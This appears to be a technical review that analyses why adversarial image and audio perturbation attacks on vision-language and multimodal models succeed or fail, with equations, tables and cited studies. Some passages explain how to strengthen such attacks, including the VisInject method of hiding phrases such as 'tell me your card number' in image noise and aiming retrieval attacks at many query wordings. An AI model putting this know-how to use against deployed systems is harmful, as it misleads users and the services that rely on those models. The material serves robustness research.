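Survey participants never saw the original beside the altered copy, so the survey tested whether an image looked suspicious, which is an easier standard for the attacker to meet than showing no difference. People who had not heard of adversarial examples rated all images higher, including the unaltered ones. According to the paper's conclusion, ECLIPSE also kept its "adversarial success" after compression in 89% of cases, but that figure counts images that lost less than 0.3 of confidence. Since the attack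 stops once the wrong label passes 0.5, some of those images may no longer have fooled the classifier.

A limit on visibility could therefore cap the success rate below or above F(ε). The cap could be lower because some perturbations within the budget are plainly visible, or higher because an attacker might use rotations or other inconspicuous changes that the budget forbids. Very small budgets mostly rule out visible perturbations. Few people would notice a change of one or two levels, so TokRA's successes at 1/255 and 2/255 probably count under both limits.

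### The cost of transfer

A transfer attack needs a larger budget because its perturbation is designed for another model's gradient. The linear case shows by how much. Let $g_i$ be the target model's gradient for pixel value i and $h_i$ the surrogate's. The attacker knows only $h_i$, so each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that its sign suggests. Let q be the share of the gradient sum $\sum_i |g_i|$ for which the two signs agree. Those pixel values lower the target's margin, and the rest raise it, so the smallest sufficient budget becomes:

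$$\varepsilon_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{\rho(x)}{2q-1}$$

With full agreement, the attacker needs a budget of ρ(x). With 75% agreement, the attacker needs twice that, as the imperfect attack on the ten photographs did. With 60%, the attacker needs five times as much, and with 50% no budget is enough. Real models aren't linear, but the formula explains why a white-box attack at 2/255 can succeed on a sample where a transfer attack at 8/255 fails.

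*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as PA-Attack, pushes the image encoder's patch vectors away from their original directions. It used larger budgets when the target's encoder differed more from the one it attacked: 2/255 and 4/255 with access to the target's encoder, 8/255 to transfer between versions of CLIP, and 16/255 to transfer to models with other encoders.

They also compared VEAttack with M-Attack, a transfer attack. Over 500 images, the perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 4.4 for VEAttack and 15.3 for M-Attack. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this would be equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 3 levels for VEAttack and 10 for M-Attack. M-Attack left visible texture and, in one picture, word-like shapes in the sky. But M-Attack had the harder goal of producing a chosen description, while VEAttack only had to disrupt the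 original one, so transfer accounts for only part of the difference.

A larger budget doesn't always make up for a poor surrogate. At 16/255, perturbations computed on Qwen-VL's encoder cut that model's captioning score from 138.5 to 19.3 but barely changed LLaVA-1.5's score.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than its similarity to the target. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on standard CLIP and on FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, with a budget of 8/255. The perturbations from standard CLIP lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE encoder only from 102.4 to 100.4, while those from FARE lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5 with a standard CLIP encoder from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues suggest that superficial noise has little effect on FARE, so the attacker has to find changes that also affect other encoders.

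Hoscilowicz and Janicki's results for proprietary models show most clearly that attacks need larger perturbations to transfer. With a limit of 0.01, their perturbations failed on all seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, which described the original website accurately. Without a limit, the best setting made four of the seven describe things that weren't there, and a fifth, Grok 4, refused to answer. Gemini 3.0 called the image "corrupted static or noise", which Hoscilowicz and Janicki counted as a failed attack, although it was a fair description of the perturbed image.

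## Does a strong match between image and text, such as colour, protect a sample?

When a photograph plainly shows a red car and the text says "a red car", the pixel values offer a simple way to check whether a change too faint to see could break the match.

Suppose the car's paint has a red value of 200 and green and blue values of 30. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can dull the paint by lowering the red by eight levels and raising the other two by eight, which gives (192, 38, 38). Most people would still call that red. The attacker can't change the hue much either. Orange is about 30 degrees from red on the colour wheel, and the largest shift toward it, to (192, 38, 22), is less than 6 degrees. Making the paint orange would take a budget of about 47 levels. Making it purple, with more blue than red, would take 86.

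This arithmetic is right about what a person sees, but the attacker only has to change how the encoder represents the paint. The encoder doesn't identify a colour by averaging it over the car, so many small changes can alter its output even if they cancel out and leave the average colour unchanged. In the earlier example of the red and blue cars, the image vector had to move by only about 0.11 to reach the boundary.

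The same arithmetic would imply that shape is protected too. If the red car stands on a grey road with all three colour channels at 120, the two surfaces differ by at least 80 levels in every channel. A perturbation of 8/255 can reduce that difference by at most 16 levels, to 64, so the car's outline stays clear. Yet attacks at 8/255 on Qwen3-VL made the model confirm an object that was not in the photograph for 98% of image pairs. The arithmetic therefore can't show that colour is safe, because it would also rule out attacks on shape, which work.

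A strong match can also have a small margin, which is the gap between the best caption's score and the next one's. The attacker has to close this gap, however high the top score is. If CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.33 with "a red car" and 0.32 with "a maroon car", the gap is only 0.01. Another photograph might match its best caption less strongly, at 0.22, but have a gap of 0.10 because the next caption scores 0.12.

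### Attacks compared by question type

The available comparisons suggest that colour is one of the weaker points of vision-language models. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked the image encoders of three open models, LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, and then asked the models questions from VQAv2. At 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions beginning with phrases such as "what room", "what animal" and "what color". The other two models also lost the most accuracy on questions about an object's type or attributes.

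*Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that colour questions were among the easiest to attack and yes-or-no questions the hardest. It tested older models, such as ViLT and LXMERT, which choose from a list of 3,129 common answers. The attack perturbed the image and replaced words in the question at the same time, so the result doesn't show the effect of perturbing the image alone.

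Some of the difference between question types comes from guessing. If an attack removed everything the image contributed, a model guessing at random would still get half of the yes-or-no questions right, but only a tenth of the colour questions if there were ten equally likely colours. Colour questions would therefore lose more accuracy even if the attack disturbed every attribute equally.

Another limitation of Cui and colleagues' results works in the opposite direction. Their attack pushed each image away from a label for its main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". It didn't target colour, so a colour answer that stayed correct may never have been attacked directly. They found that models often still correctly answered questions about something other than the attacked object, especially the background.

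One example in the supplement to *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* is a photograph of a white cockatoo, attacked at a plainly visible budget of 51/255. After the attack, LLaVA described a painting of a forest with strange creatures but still answered that the animal was white. InstructBLIP described an orange spiral on a white background and also answered "white", though this may have come from the background it described. BLIP2 described an orange background with circles and answered that the animal was orange, in line with its false description.

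A colour answer can also survive an attack because the model would have given it without the image, as Mei and colleagues suggested for the zebra. This tendency to prefer answers that commonly go with the question is called a language prior. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) reports a case of it. The researchers used 5,000 source photographs to try to make question-answering models give particular answers to particular questions. They succeeded with every photograph for nine of the ten question-answer pairs, and with none for the tenth.

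For one model, the impossible pair was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan". For the other, it was a question about why a girl was standing in the middle of a room, with the answer "playing wii". No other attack method worked on these pairs either. The difficult pairs tended to be rare in the training data, so the researchers suspected a language prior. Since no photograph worked, the resistance can't have come from a strong match between a photograph and the text.

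None of these studies isolates colour. In a controlled test, researchers would ask a model about the colour, identity, number and position of the same objects in the same photographs, with the same number of possible answers to each question. They would attack each answer separately, using the same budget and number of steps. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations would then show whether the samples lie farther from the decision boundary for colour than for the other attributes.

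Better evidence suggests that resistance depends on how developers trained the encoder. Malik found that standard CLIP leaves multimodal models severely vulnerable to perturbations of size 8/255, and that robust encoders transfer best to these models after large-scale adversarial training on images and text together. Training the whole model around such an encoder, instead of plugging a robust encoder into an existing model, raised captioning scores under strong attack by an average of 28 points and raised accuracy on questions about images by 11.7%.

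### Large objects with strong texture

Something visible in a photograph can still help predict whether an attack will fail. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found that images with small or weakly textured objects are easier to attack. They propose a measure called Object Texture Intensity, which needs no access to the model under attack:

$$\text{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{C \times H \times W}\,\big\|\,\text{object}(x) \odot (f * x)\,\big\|_1$$

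C is the number of colour channels, and H and W are the image's height and width. The mask object(x) is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere. The filter f is the Sobel operator, which responds to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The symbol ∗ means sliding the filter across the image, and ⊙ means multiplying the result by the mask, pixel by pixel. The formula adds the absolute values and divides by the size of the image.

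If an object covers 40% of the image and the filter's average response on it is 50, the score is 20. An object that covers 10% with an average response of 20 scores 2, so by this measure its image is much easier to attack.

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, shrinking or blurring an object removes information that a classifier needs, which should bring the image closer to the decision boundary. Second, adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, so they may be less able to overwhelm an object with strong detail of its own.

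In the main test, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by score and attacked the lowest-scoring 10%. These were transfer attacks at 10/255, with one model as the surrogate and eight others as targets. The table shows how much higher the success rate was for these images than for randomly selected ones.

| Type of attack | Budget | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 10/255 | 13.4 points |
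| Untargeted, several surrogates | 10/255 | 13.6 points |
| Untargeted, against adversarially trained models | Not stated | 12.2 points |
| Targeted, one surrogate | 16/255 | 6.8 points |

The measure also worked for two attacks that only query the target model. Both needed smaller perturbations on low-scoring images. It also worked on 200 medical images in which the model had to outline growths in the digestive tract. Selecting images by object size or overall texture alone beat random selection, but combining the two worked better. Object size was generally more useful than texture.

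Part of the gain may not reflect a difference in resistance, because the success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, including those that were already wrong. Liang and colleagues note that small, weakly textured objects are harder to classify. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of all images before any attack but 30% of the low-scoring ones, and the attack flips half of the correct answers in both groups. The success rates would be 60% and 65%, a gain of five points even though the attack was equally effective on both groups. The results also come from single runs.

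These experiments did not include vision-language models, and texture did not predict success in a later test on Qwen2.5-VL. The texture measure also does not support the claim about colour, because the Sobel operator gives zero on any area of uniform colour, however vivid. A smooth red car would score low for its size, while a zebra's stripes would raise its score whatever their colours.

### Can the text correct a disturbed image?

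Another version of the claim is that a perturbation can disturb the image, but the text may make up for it. If both inputs carry the same information, the model can still find the answer in the one the attacker did not change. This redundancy would make attacks on a single input fail more often than attacks on both.

Wang, Hu and Hong (2023), in *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation*, tested models that write the last sentence of a story from its first four sentences and a picture. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and alter at most two words. An attack succeeded if it at least halved the ending's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference ending. The table gives the success rates against one of the models, MGCL, on two sets of stories:

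| Stories | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIST-E | 22.5% | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| LSMDC-E | 15.1% | 45.6% | 47.2% |

Attacks on only one input usually failed, and attacking both worked best. Wang and colleagues conclude that the undisturbed input can correct the disturbed one, which they give as the reason every single-input attack failed on one story.

The success rates alone don't establish this. If an attacker tried the image-only and text-only attacks separately on every VIST-E story and kept whichever worked, the combined success rate would be between 38.5% and 60.9%, depending on how many stories both attacks broke. The joint attack's 50.4% is within that range, so it may not have broken any story that withstood both of the others. If redundancy protects samples, the joint attack should break some of those stories, but checking this requires results for each story.

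On LSMDC-E, disturbing the image as well as the text added less than two points. This suggests that MGCL relied mostly on the text there, rather than having two good sources for the same answer. Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed joint attacks supports this, because in many of them the ending had little to do with the image even before the attack.

Cui and colleagues found a much stronger effect on ScienceQA, a set of science questions that often come with explanatory text. At 8/255, their attacks reduced the encoders' accuracy at matching images with captions to below 1%, but the three vision-language models' accuracy on the questions fell by less than 7% of its original value. The attacks did much more damage when the models had to describe photographs without such text. BLIP2's score for matching its descriptions with the correct captions fell from 32% to 1.4% under PGD.

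Cui and colleagues conclude that context in the question protects the models. They used this as a defence by adding questions to the prompt about whether particular objects were present, which made attacks on image classification less effective.

In one of their examples, again at 51/255, BLIP2 described an attacked photograph of two giraffes as an abstract circular pattern and, when asked what the animals were, answered "octopus". When asked how many giraffes there were, it correctly answered two. The question contained the word "giraffes", and two is a likely guess when a question implies that there are several. LLaVA and InstructBLIP answered zero to the same question, so this context didn't always help.

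A simpler possible explanation for the ScienceQA result is that many questions didn't need the image. A useful control would replace each image with a blank one. If accuracy hardly changed, the attack failed only because the image was irrelevant to the answer. If accuracy fell sharply with a blank image but not with an attacked one, the attacked image must still have carried useful information, and the text alone would not explain why the attack failed.

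### When one disturbed input is enough

In the hateful memes that Evtimov and colleagues attacked, the text can't replace the image. The same words may be hateful over one picture and harmless over another, and the dataset deliberately includes such pairs. The 98% success rate for image attacks with full access applies to models whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model. These attacks had a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255, so the perturbations may well have been visible.

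Full-access attacks flipped only 24% of memes for another group of models, which use a separate object detector to pick out image regions. This low rate is not good evidence of resistance, because one step in the detector has no usable gradient and the attack had to work in two stages. The researchers call the 24% a lower bound. An attack that used only the public detector flipped 45%. It altered a meme's image so that the detector's internal output resembled that of another meme with the same words and the opposite label.

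Attacking the text alone flipped the models' predictions for at most 25 to 30% of the memes, even when the changes made the words unreadable. When the attacker lacked full access to the model, attacks on both inputs were the strongest, flipping up to 73% of predictions, compared with an average of 44% for image attacks. How the models combined image and text made little difference to their resistance when the attacker changed only one input.

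Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, prove that a second input can even make a model easier to attack. Suppose a model adds a score for the sound to a score for the picture and answers correctly if the total is negative. If the sound scores −5 and the picture scores 2, the total is −3 and the answer is correct. An attack that raises the sound's score to −1 makes the total 1 and the answer wrong, although a model that used only the sound would still be right. The attack would have to raise the sound's score by 5 to fool the sound-only model, but only by 3 to fool the combined one.

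The proof requires the two inputs to disagree before the attack. If the picture had scored −2 instead, the attacker would have had to raise the sound's score by 7, and the second input would have helped. The theorem therefore shows that a second input doesn't always add protection, but it doesn't apply to samples where both inputs support the correct answer.

The experiments show both possibilities. AudioSet contains short video clips labelled using a set of 527 sound types, and Kinetics-Sounds contains clips of 34 kinds of activity. The AudioSet scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when the labels are ranked perfectly.

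| Input attacked | AudioSet | Kinetics-Sounds (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 86.5% |
| Sound | 0.310 | 85.6% |
| Picture | 0.339 | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.182 | 5.0% |

On AudioSet, leaving one input undisturbed limited the damage. A model that used only sound fell to 0.183 under attack, while the combined model still scored 0.310 when the attacker disturbed only the sound. When the attacker disturbed both inputs, the combined model did no better than the sound-only model.

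On Kinetics-Sounds, the undisturbed sound barely helped once the attacker had disturbed the picture. Li and colleagues note that a model using only the sound performs poorly on this dataset. The clips contain sound related to the activity, but the model evidently couldn't identify the activity from it.

### An input that takes over

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take sound, video and text together by changing only the sound. They computed one ten-second perturbation and added it to every clip, repeating it for longer clips. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, the strongest version of the attack turned 96% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers into wrong ones.

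Many AVQA questions require both sound and video, so neither can fully replace the other. Perturbing the sound cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, which is probably well below random guessing. Losing the sound can't fully explain such a low score, so the perturbation must have pushed the model away from the correct answers. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, which gave little sign that the sound was corrupt.

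The perturbations may have been perceptible. The table compares three versions of the attack by success rate and by the perturbation's power relative to the original sound, calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios.

| What the attack did | Success on AVQA | Power relative to the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Combined all six of the study's objectives | 96.0% | 4.2 times |
| Moved the sound encoder's output away from its original direction | 89.1% | 1.5 times |
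| Made the model pay more attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.9 times |

Hussain and colleagues use an adapted version of LPIPS to support their description of the last two as causing little perceptual distortion. But a perturbation about as powerful as the sound is probably audible, and they did not test it on listeners. The 96% result is therefore strong evidence that one corrupt input can mislead the whole model, but weak evidence about imperceptible attacks.

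The version of the attack that drew attention to the sound shows how redundancy can fail to protect a sample even when another input contains the answer. Attention layers compute their weights from the input, so a perturbation can increase the influence of the input it corrupts. A separate version, which reduced attention to the video, succeeded on only 18.7% of the samples.

The strongest perturbation flipped only 13.8% of the answers on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, but it was computed on AVQA. A perturbation computed on Music-AVQA itself flipped 89%, so the low figure doesn't mean that those samples resist attack.

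### The conditions for protection

In a simple model that adds the contributions of image and text, the effect of the text is easy to calculate. Let $m_I$ be the image's contribution to the margin, $m_T$ the text's contribution, and $g_i$ the effect of pixel value i. If the attacker changes only the image, the smallest sufficient budget in the linear case is:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{m_I + m_T}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

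Suppose the image contributes 3 and the gradient sum is 600. If the text contributes nothing, the attacker needs a budget of 1.3/255. This rises to 3.0/255 if the text favours the same answer and contributes 4, and falls to 0.9/255 if the text slightly favours a rival and contributes −1.

The text therefore helps only if it favours the correct answer independently of the image and the model gives it enough weight. In Kinetics-Sounds, the sound had too little effect on the model's answer to make up for a perturbed image. In models with attention layers, perturbing the image can also change $m_T$, so the text helps only if the perturbation does not reduce the text's influence.

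Most questions about colour don't meet these conditions. "What colour is the car?" limits the answer to colours but doesn't favour red over blue. When CLIP compares a photograph with "a red car" and "a blue car", the text includes both answers, so only the image provides information about the car's colour, however strongly it matches "a red car".

The text can help when it names an object with a usual colour, such as a fire engine, or states the colour, as in "Is the red car parked?" A model might then keep describing the car as red after an attack on the image. But a model that relies on the text this way could also call a blue car red when asked about a "red car".

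## Does ambiguous meaning make an attack fail?

"Ambiguous" can mean two things in an explanation of a failed attack. The input may have several plausible readings, as when a blurred animal could be a cat or a small dog, or the test may accept several answers, as when "sofa" and "couch" both count as right. Either can occur without the other. A sharp photograph of a sofa has one reading and two acceptable names, while the test may accept only "cat" for the blurred animal and count "dog" as an error.

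An input with two plausible readings should be easier to attack. If a model scores "cat" barely above "dog", the margin is small, and attacks tend to succeed when the margin is small. Attributing a failed untargeted attack to ambiguity therefore requires explaining why the nearly tied answer didn't change.

When an attack appears to fail, the model's answer may often have changed to another one that the test also accepts. Similarly, a targeted attack can produce an answer that is related to its target but doesn't match it. In other cases, the model's answer was already wrong before the attack, so the sample is not a failed attack, although some success rates count it as one.

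### When the new answer is also right

The usual score for visual question answering compares the model's answer with those of ten human annotators. In its simple form, the score for an answer a is:

$$\text{score}(a) = \min\left(\frac{n_a}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of annotators who gave that answer, so any answer shared by at least three of them gets a full score. Suppose six annotators call a dog "brown" and four call it "tan". An attack that turns "brown" into "tan" changes the answer but leaves the score at 100%, so it succeeds if researchers count changed answers and fails if they count drops in score.

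Partial marks make successful attacks even harder to count. If five annotators had said "brown", four "tan" and one "beige", an attack that produced "beige" would cut the score to 33%. Whether this counts as a success depends on the researcher's cutoff.

Under this score, an attack succeeds only if it crosses the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which can be much farther away than the nearest boundary. Suppose the model gives "brown" a raw score of 9, "tan" 8.8 and "black" 5. In the linear case, if the gradient sum is 60 for the gap to "tan" and 500 for the gap to "black", the boundary with "tan" is about 0.9/255 away and the boundary with "black" about 2.0/255. The gradient sum for "tan" is small because the scores of similar words tend to rise and fall together. At a budget of 1/255, an attacker can change the answer to "tan" but not to "black".

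The standard attack may also waste its budget on the wrong boundary. With cross-entropy loss and "brown" as the correct answer, the gradients with respect to the three scores are about −0.456, 0.446 and 0.010. Nearly all the upward push goes to "tan", which costs the model nothing. The attacker can avoid this by lowering the combined probability of both acceptable answers:

$$J = -\log\big(p_{\text{brown}} + p_{\text{tan}}\big)$$

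The gradients are then about −0.005, −0.004 and 0.010, so the attack pushes both acceptable answers down and "black" up. If it succeeds where the first attack failed, the first attack failed because it targeted the wrong change, not because the sample was robust.

### Several right captions

Retrieval has the same problem when an image has several correct captions. Flickr30K, a common dataset for this task, has five captions per photograph, as Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*. If an attack pushes the best of the five out of first place, another correct caption can replace it, and the search still counts as correct.

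An attack also usually succeeds less often when a right answer may appear anywhere in the top 5 or top 10, instead of only in first place. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, report all three rates. They computed perturbations on CLIP at 16/255, altered the text as well, and tried the results on ALBEF:

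| Search | Rank 1 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, captions for an image | 35.2% | 20.4% | 15.6% |
| Flickr30K, image for a caption | 38.9% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| COCO, captions for an image | 38.7% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| COCO, image for a caption | 32.0% | 32.8% | 29.3% |

In the first row, the same attack on the same model succeeds less than half as often at rank 10 as at rank 1. On both datasets, the success rate falls more steeply in searches for captions, which have about five right answers, than in searches for images, which have one. This pattern is consistent with the extra right answers hiding some of the damage, but the two searches also differ in other ways, including the number of candidates they rank.

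The last row shows that a looser rule doesn't always lower the reported rate. Wang and colleagues define success as the share of correct searches before the attack minus the share after it. Before the attack, more searches are correct at rank 5 than at rank 1, so the attack has more to spoil, even though each is harder to spoil.

Extra captions offered almost no protection at rank 1 when the attacker had full access to the model. Gao and colleagues limited the image perturbation to 8/255 and changed at most one word of the text, and their attack succeeded on more than 99.8% of Flickr30K searches for each of four models. The attack could keep all five correct captions out of first place.

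### Near the target but not on it

A targeted attack can greatly change an answer and still miss its goal, as in the partial replacements that Zhang and colleagues found on Qwen3-VL. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fooled UniDiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, 73.3% of the time and reached the target 23.1% of the time.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) focused their experiment on this distinction. They chose seven phrases that an attacker might want a model to write, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they computed an image that pushed several open models toward writing it, whichever of 60 harmless questions the user asked. An existing network then turned that image into faint noise, which they added to ordinary pictures within a budget of 16/255.

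The experiment used three groups of two to four models to compute the attack images and seven pictures to carry the noise. The models answered 15 questions about each attacked picture and its original, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged how far each answer differed from the original answer and, separately, whether it contained anything related to the attacker's phrase. A simple text comparison also measured how much the wording had changed.

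| Model | Wording changed | Answer substantially changed | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

The gap between the first two columns comes from answers that the model reworded without changing their meaning much. These make up about 44% of the pairs for Qwen2-VL-2B, so its attack success rate is 100% if any new wording counts as a success, but 56% if the meaning has to change substantially.

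Related meanings explain very few of the targeted failures. Only 50 answers contained any target content. Two gave the target phrase itself, 17 gave something of the same kind, and 31 had only a loosely related theme. In one of the 17, the target was "tell me your card number", and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Under an exact-match rule, the failures would include these 48 near misses and more than 6,500 answers with no trace of the target.

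The low delivery rate is partly due to the method. Liu and Lao suggest that turning the first image into noise preserves the general kind of content but loses the particular words. A more direct attack might deliver the phrase more often at the same budget. BLIP-2, which contributes a third of the pairs, also lowers the pooled rates. Without it, the judge found a substantial change in 70% of answers and target content in 1.1%.

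They also argue that the target is more likely to appear in the answer when the picture already suggests something similar, as a bill suggests account numbers. If so, an input that allows many readings would help a targeted attack. Both answers that contained the target phrase itself came from screenshots, which fits the argument. But answers with any target content were about as common for the four screenshots and documents (0.77%) as for the three photographs (0.74%).

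The judge's verdicts depend on what it counts as related. Liu and Lao compared them with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on about a hundred pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.77 for target content and 0.64 for the degree of change, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both raters were language models, so the comparison can't show how often people would agree with either.

### When the attacker knows only part of the target

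Sometimes the attacker's goal is ambiguous. A dishonest seller may want a product photograph to come first in searches for handbags, without knowing whether shoppers will type "red leather handbag" or "lightweight canvas tote". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. They attacked three models that, like CLIP, match inputs by comparing vectors. They had full access to the models and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

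An older method moves the image's vector toward the vector of one chosen text. In one example, an image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" came first for that query but dropped sharply for "A walking elephant". The newer method aims at the average of many plausible texts: 10 for classification and 50 for retrieval. The researchers tested both methods on wordings that the attacker had not used:

| Attack aimed at | Classification | Retrieval at rank 1 |
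|---|---|---|
| One wording | 93.2% | 46.5% |
| Many wordings | 98.3% | 77.7% |

A short calculation shows why aiming at one wording can fail. Let z be the vector of a possible text, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average of all such vectors. If the attacker picks one text at random and matches it perfectly, the image's expected similarity to the possible texts is:

$$\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - \operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{Var}[z])$$

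The last term measures how widely the texts are spread. If they all mean nearly the same thing, it is close to zero, and an image that matches one nearly matches them all. If it is 0.4, a perfect match with one text gives an average similarity of only 0.6, and another image may well match the user's actual query better.

Zhang and colleagues found that search queries were more spread out than the descriptions of a category, which fits the lower success rates in retrieval. This spread can't be the whole reason for the lower rates, since the tasks also use different candidates. The one-wording attack became competitive on COCO only when the attacker knew three keywords from the query.

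Every attack in the table had the same budget of 8/255, so about 31 percentage points of the failures in retrieval came from aiming at a single wording. An attack within that budget could succeed on those images. Even the better attack failed on the rest, and the success rates alone don't show whether using different texts would have worked.

### Samples that were wrong from the start

Before any attack, a model is more likely to be marked wrong on ambiguous inputs than on clear ones. If people are split between "cat" and "dog" and the label is "cat", a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong, although its answer is reasonable.

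Ambiguous images look more resistant than they are if researchers divide the number of successful attacks by all images, including those the model got wrong before the attack.

Researchers may also remove ambiguous samples before testing models. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) examines image-label pairs that people had submitted to a contest to find image classifiers' mistakes. For 38% of the pairs, human raters reached no clear majority on whether the label fitted. The analysis of six models used only the pairs with a clear verdict, and all six models disagreed with the human verdict on 10.8% of them. The images were ordinary photographs with no computed perturbation. Removing ambiguous samples makes "wrong" easier to define, but researchers who test an attack only on the remaining samples can't learn how ambiguity affects it.

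### Does human disagreement predict attack success?

The most direct test would compare how much people disagree about a sample with how easily an attack changes the model's answer. No published study appears to have done this for multimodal models, and the nearest evidence comes from image classifiers.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday et al., 2019) collected many human labels for every test image in CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary classifiers did not show the same uncertainty as people. A model may therefore classify an image that divides people with a large margin, in which case the image's ambiguity is no reason to expect its label to be easy to flip. Training classifiers on the full spread of human labels brought their uncertainty closer to people's and made them more robust to attack.

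Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these labels to define the uncertainty of an image x with the official label c:

$$u(x) = 1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{j \neq c} \eta_j(x)$$

Here $\eta_j(x)$ is the share of people who chose label j. If everyone chose the official label, the uncertainty is 0. If 60% chose "cat", the official label, and 40% chose "dog", it is 0.8. A value above 1 means more people chose one other label than chose the official one.

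Zhang and Evans found that the images leading classifiers got wrong had much higher uncertainty than randomly chosen images. Uncertainty strongly affected accuracy both with and without an attack, and they suggest that classifiers could become more robust by declining to answer on uncertain images. These results suggest that ambiguity makes images more vulnerable, which is the opposite of the proposal that it makes attacks fail.

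However, accuracy under attack doesn't show whether ambiguity makes an attack fail, because it also counts errors the model made before the attack. A fair comparison of clear and disputed images requires the attack's success rate at each level of disagreement, measured only on images the model initially got right.

Models can also misclassify images that people agree on. In a test described in *Defuse* (2021), people agreed slightly less about generated images of digits from regions where the model made mistakes, but they still agreed on most of them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used images generated to make adversarially trained classifiers disagree with one another or with people's judgements. The targeted classifiers matched people's choices only about as often as chance, even on images that every observer put in the same category. Neither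 study tested small changes to existing photographs, so the results don't show how far such photographs lie from the decision boundary.

Visual question answering would suit the missing test well, because each question already comes with ten human answers. For every question the model answers correctly, researchers could search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and the smallest that makes it unacceptable. If the first perturbation is smaller when the human answers disagree, but the second is not, then ambiguity makes the model's answer easier to change but no easier to make unacceptable.

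## Can the image be corrupted inside the model while the answer stays correct?

A perturbation can alter the vectors that the image encoder produces without changing the written answer, because the answer also depends on later stages. A projection layer passes the vectors to the language model, which combines them with the question and with its language prior, meaning the answers that are likely based on text alone.

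The projection layer is unlikely to stop it. For LLaVA with a linear projection, Mei and colleagues prove in the VEAttack paper that:

$$\|\Delta z_m\| \geq \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z_v\|$$

Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the encoder's vectors, $\Delta z_m$ is the change after the projection, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the projection can scale a change. If this factor is above zero, part of every change reaches the language model. The result doesn't cover what the language model does with the change.

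Suppose a user asks what colour a fire engine is. The margin of "red" over "green" is 8, with 5 coming from the image and 3 from the language prior. An attack that changes the image's contribution to −2 leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers "red" even though the image vectors now favour "green". If the fire engine were green, the same prior would help the attacker.

An attack can also corrupt vectors that never reach the language model. CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch, and models such as LLaVA typically use only the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues calculate that, with 256 patches, an attack on the summary vector disturbs the language model's input at most about a fifth as much as an equally large change made directly to the patch vectors.

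### Teacher forcing and free generation

An attacker who wants a particular sentence needs a loss that covers all its words. The usual choice is:

$$J = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\ x+\delta,\ q\big)$$

The target words are $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $q$ is the question. The loss scores each target word given the correct earlier words, a method called teacher forcing. In free generation, the model conditions on its own earlier words instead, so a wrong first word changes the context for all the others.

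Suppose the target is "A coconut.", which the model handles as three tokens: "A", "coconut" and the full stop. Under attack, their teacher-forced probabilities are 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99, so the mean loss is only 0.41. But if "The" has a probability of 0.60 as the first word, the model starts with "The" and may go on to describe the photograph correctly. The 0.99 probability for "coconut" applies only after "A", which the model didn't write.

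If every target word has a teacher-forced probability above 0.5, no other word can be more probable, so a model that always picks the most probable word must write the whole target. A mean loss close enough to zero guarantees this. For a three-word target, any mean loss below 0.23 is low enough, because a single word with probability 0.5 or less would add at least that much to the mean. If free generation still fails, something else must have changed between the two runs, such as the prompt, the rounding of pixel values, or the rule for choosing words.

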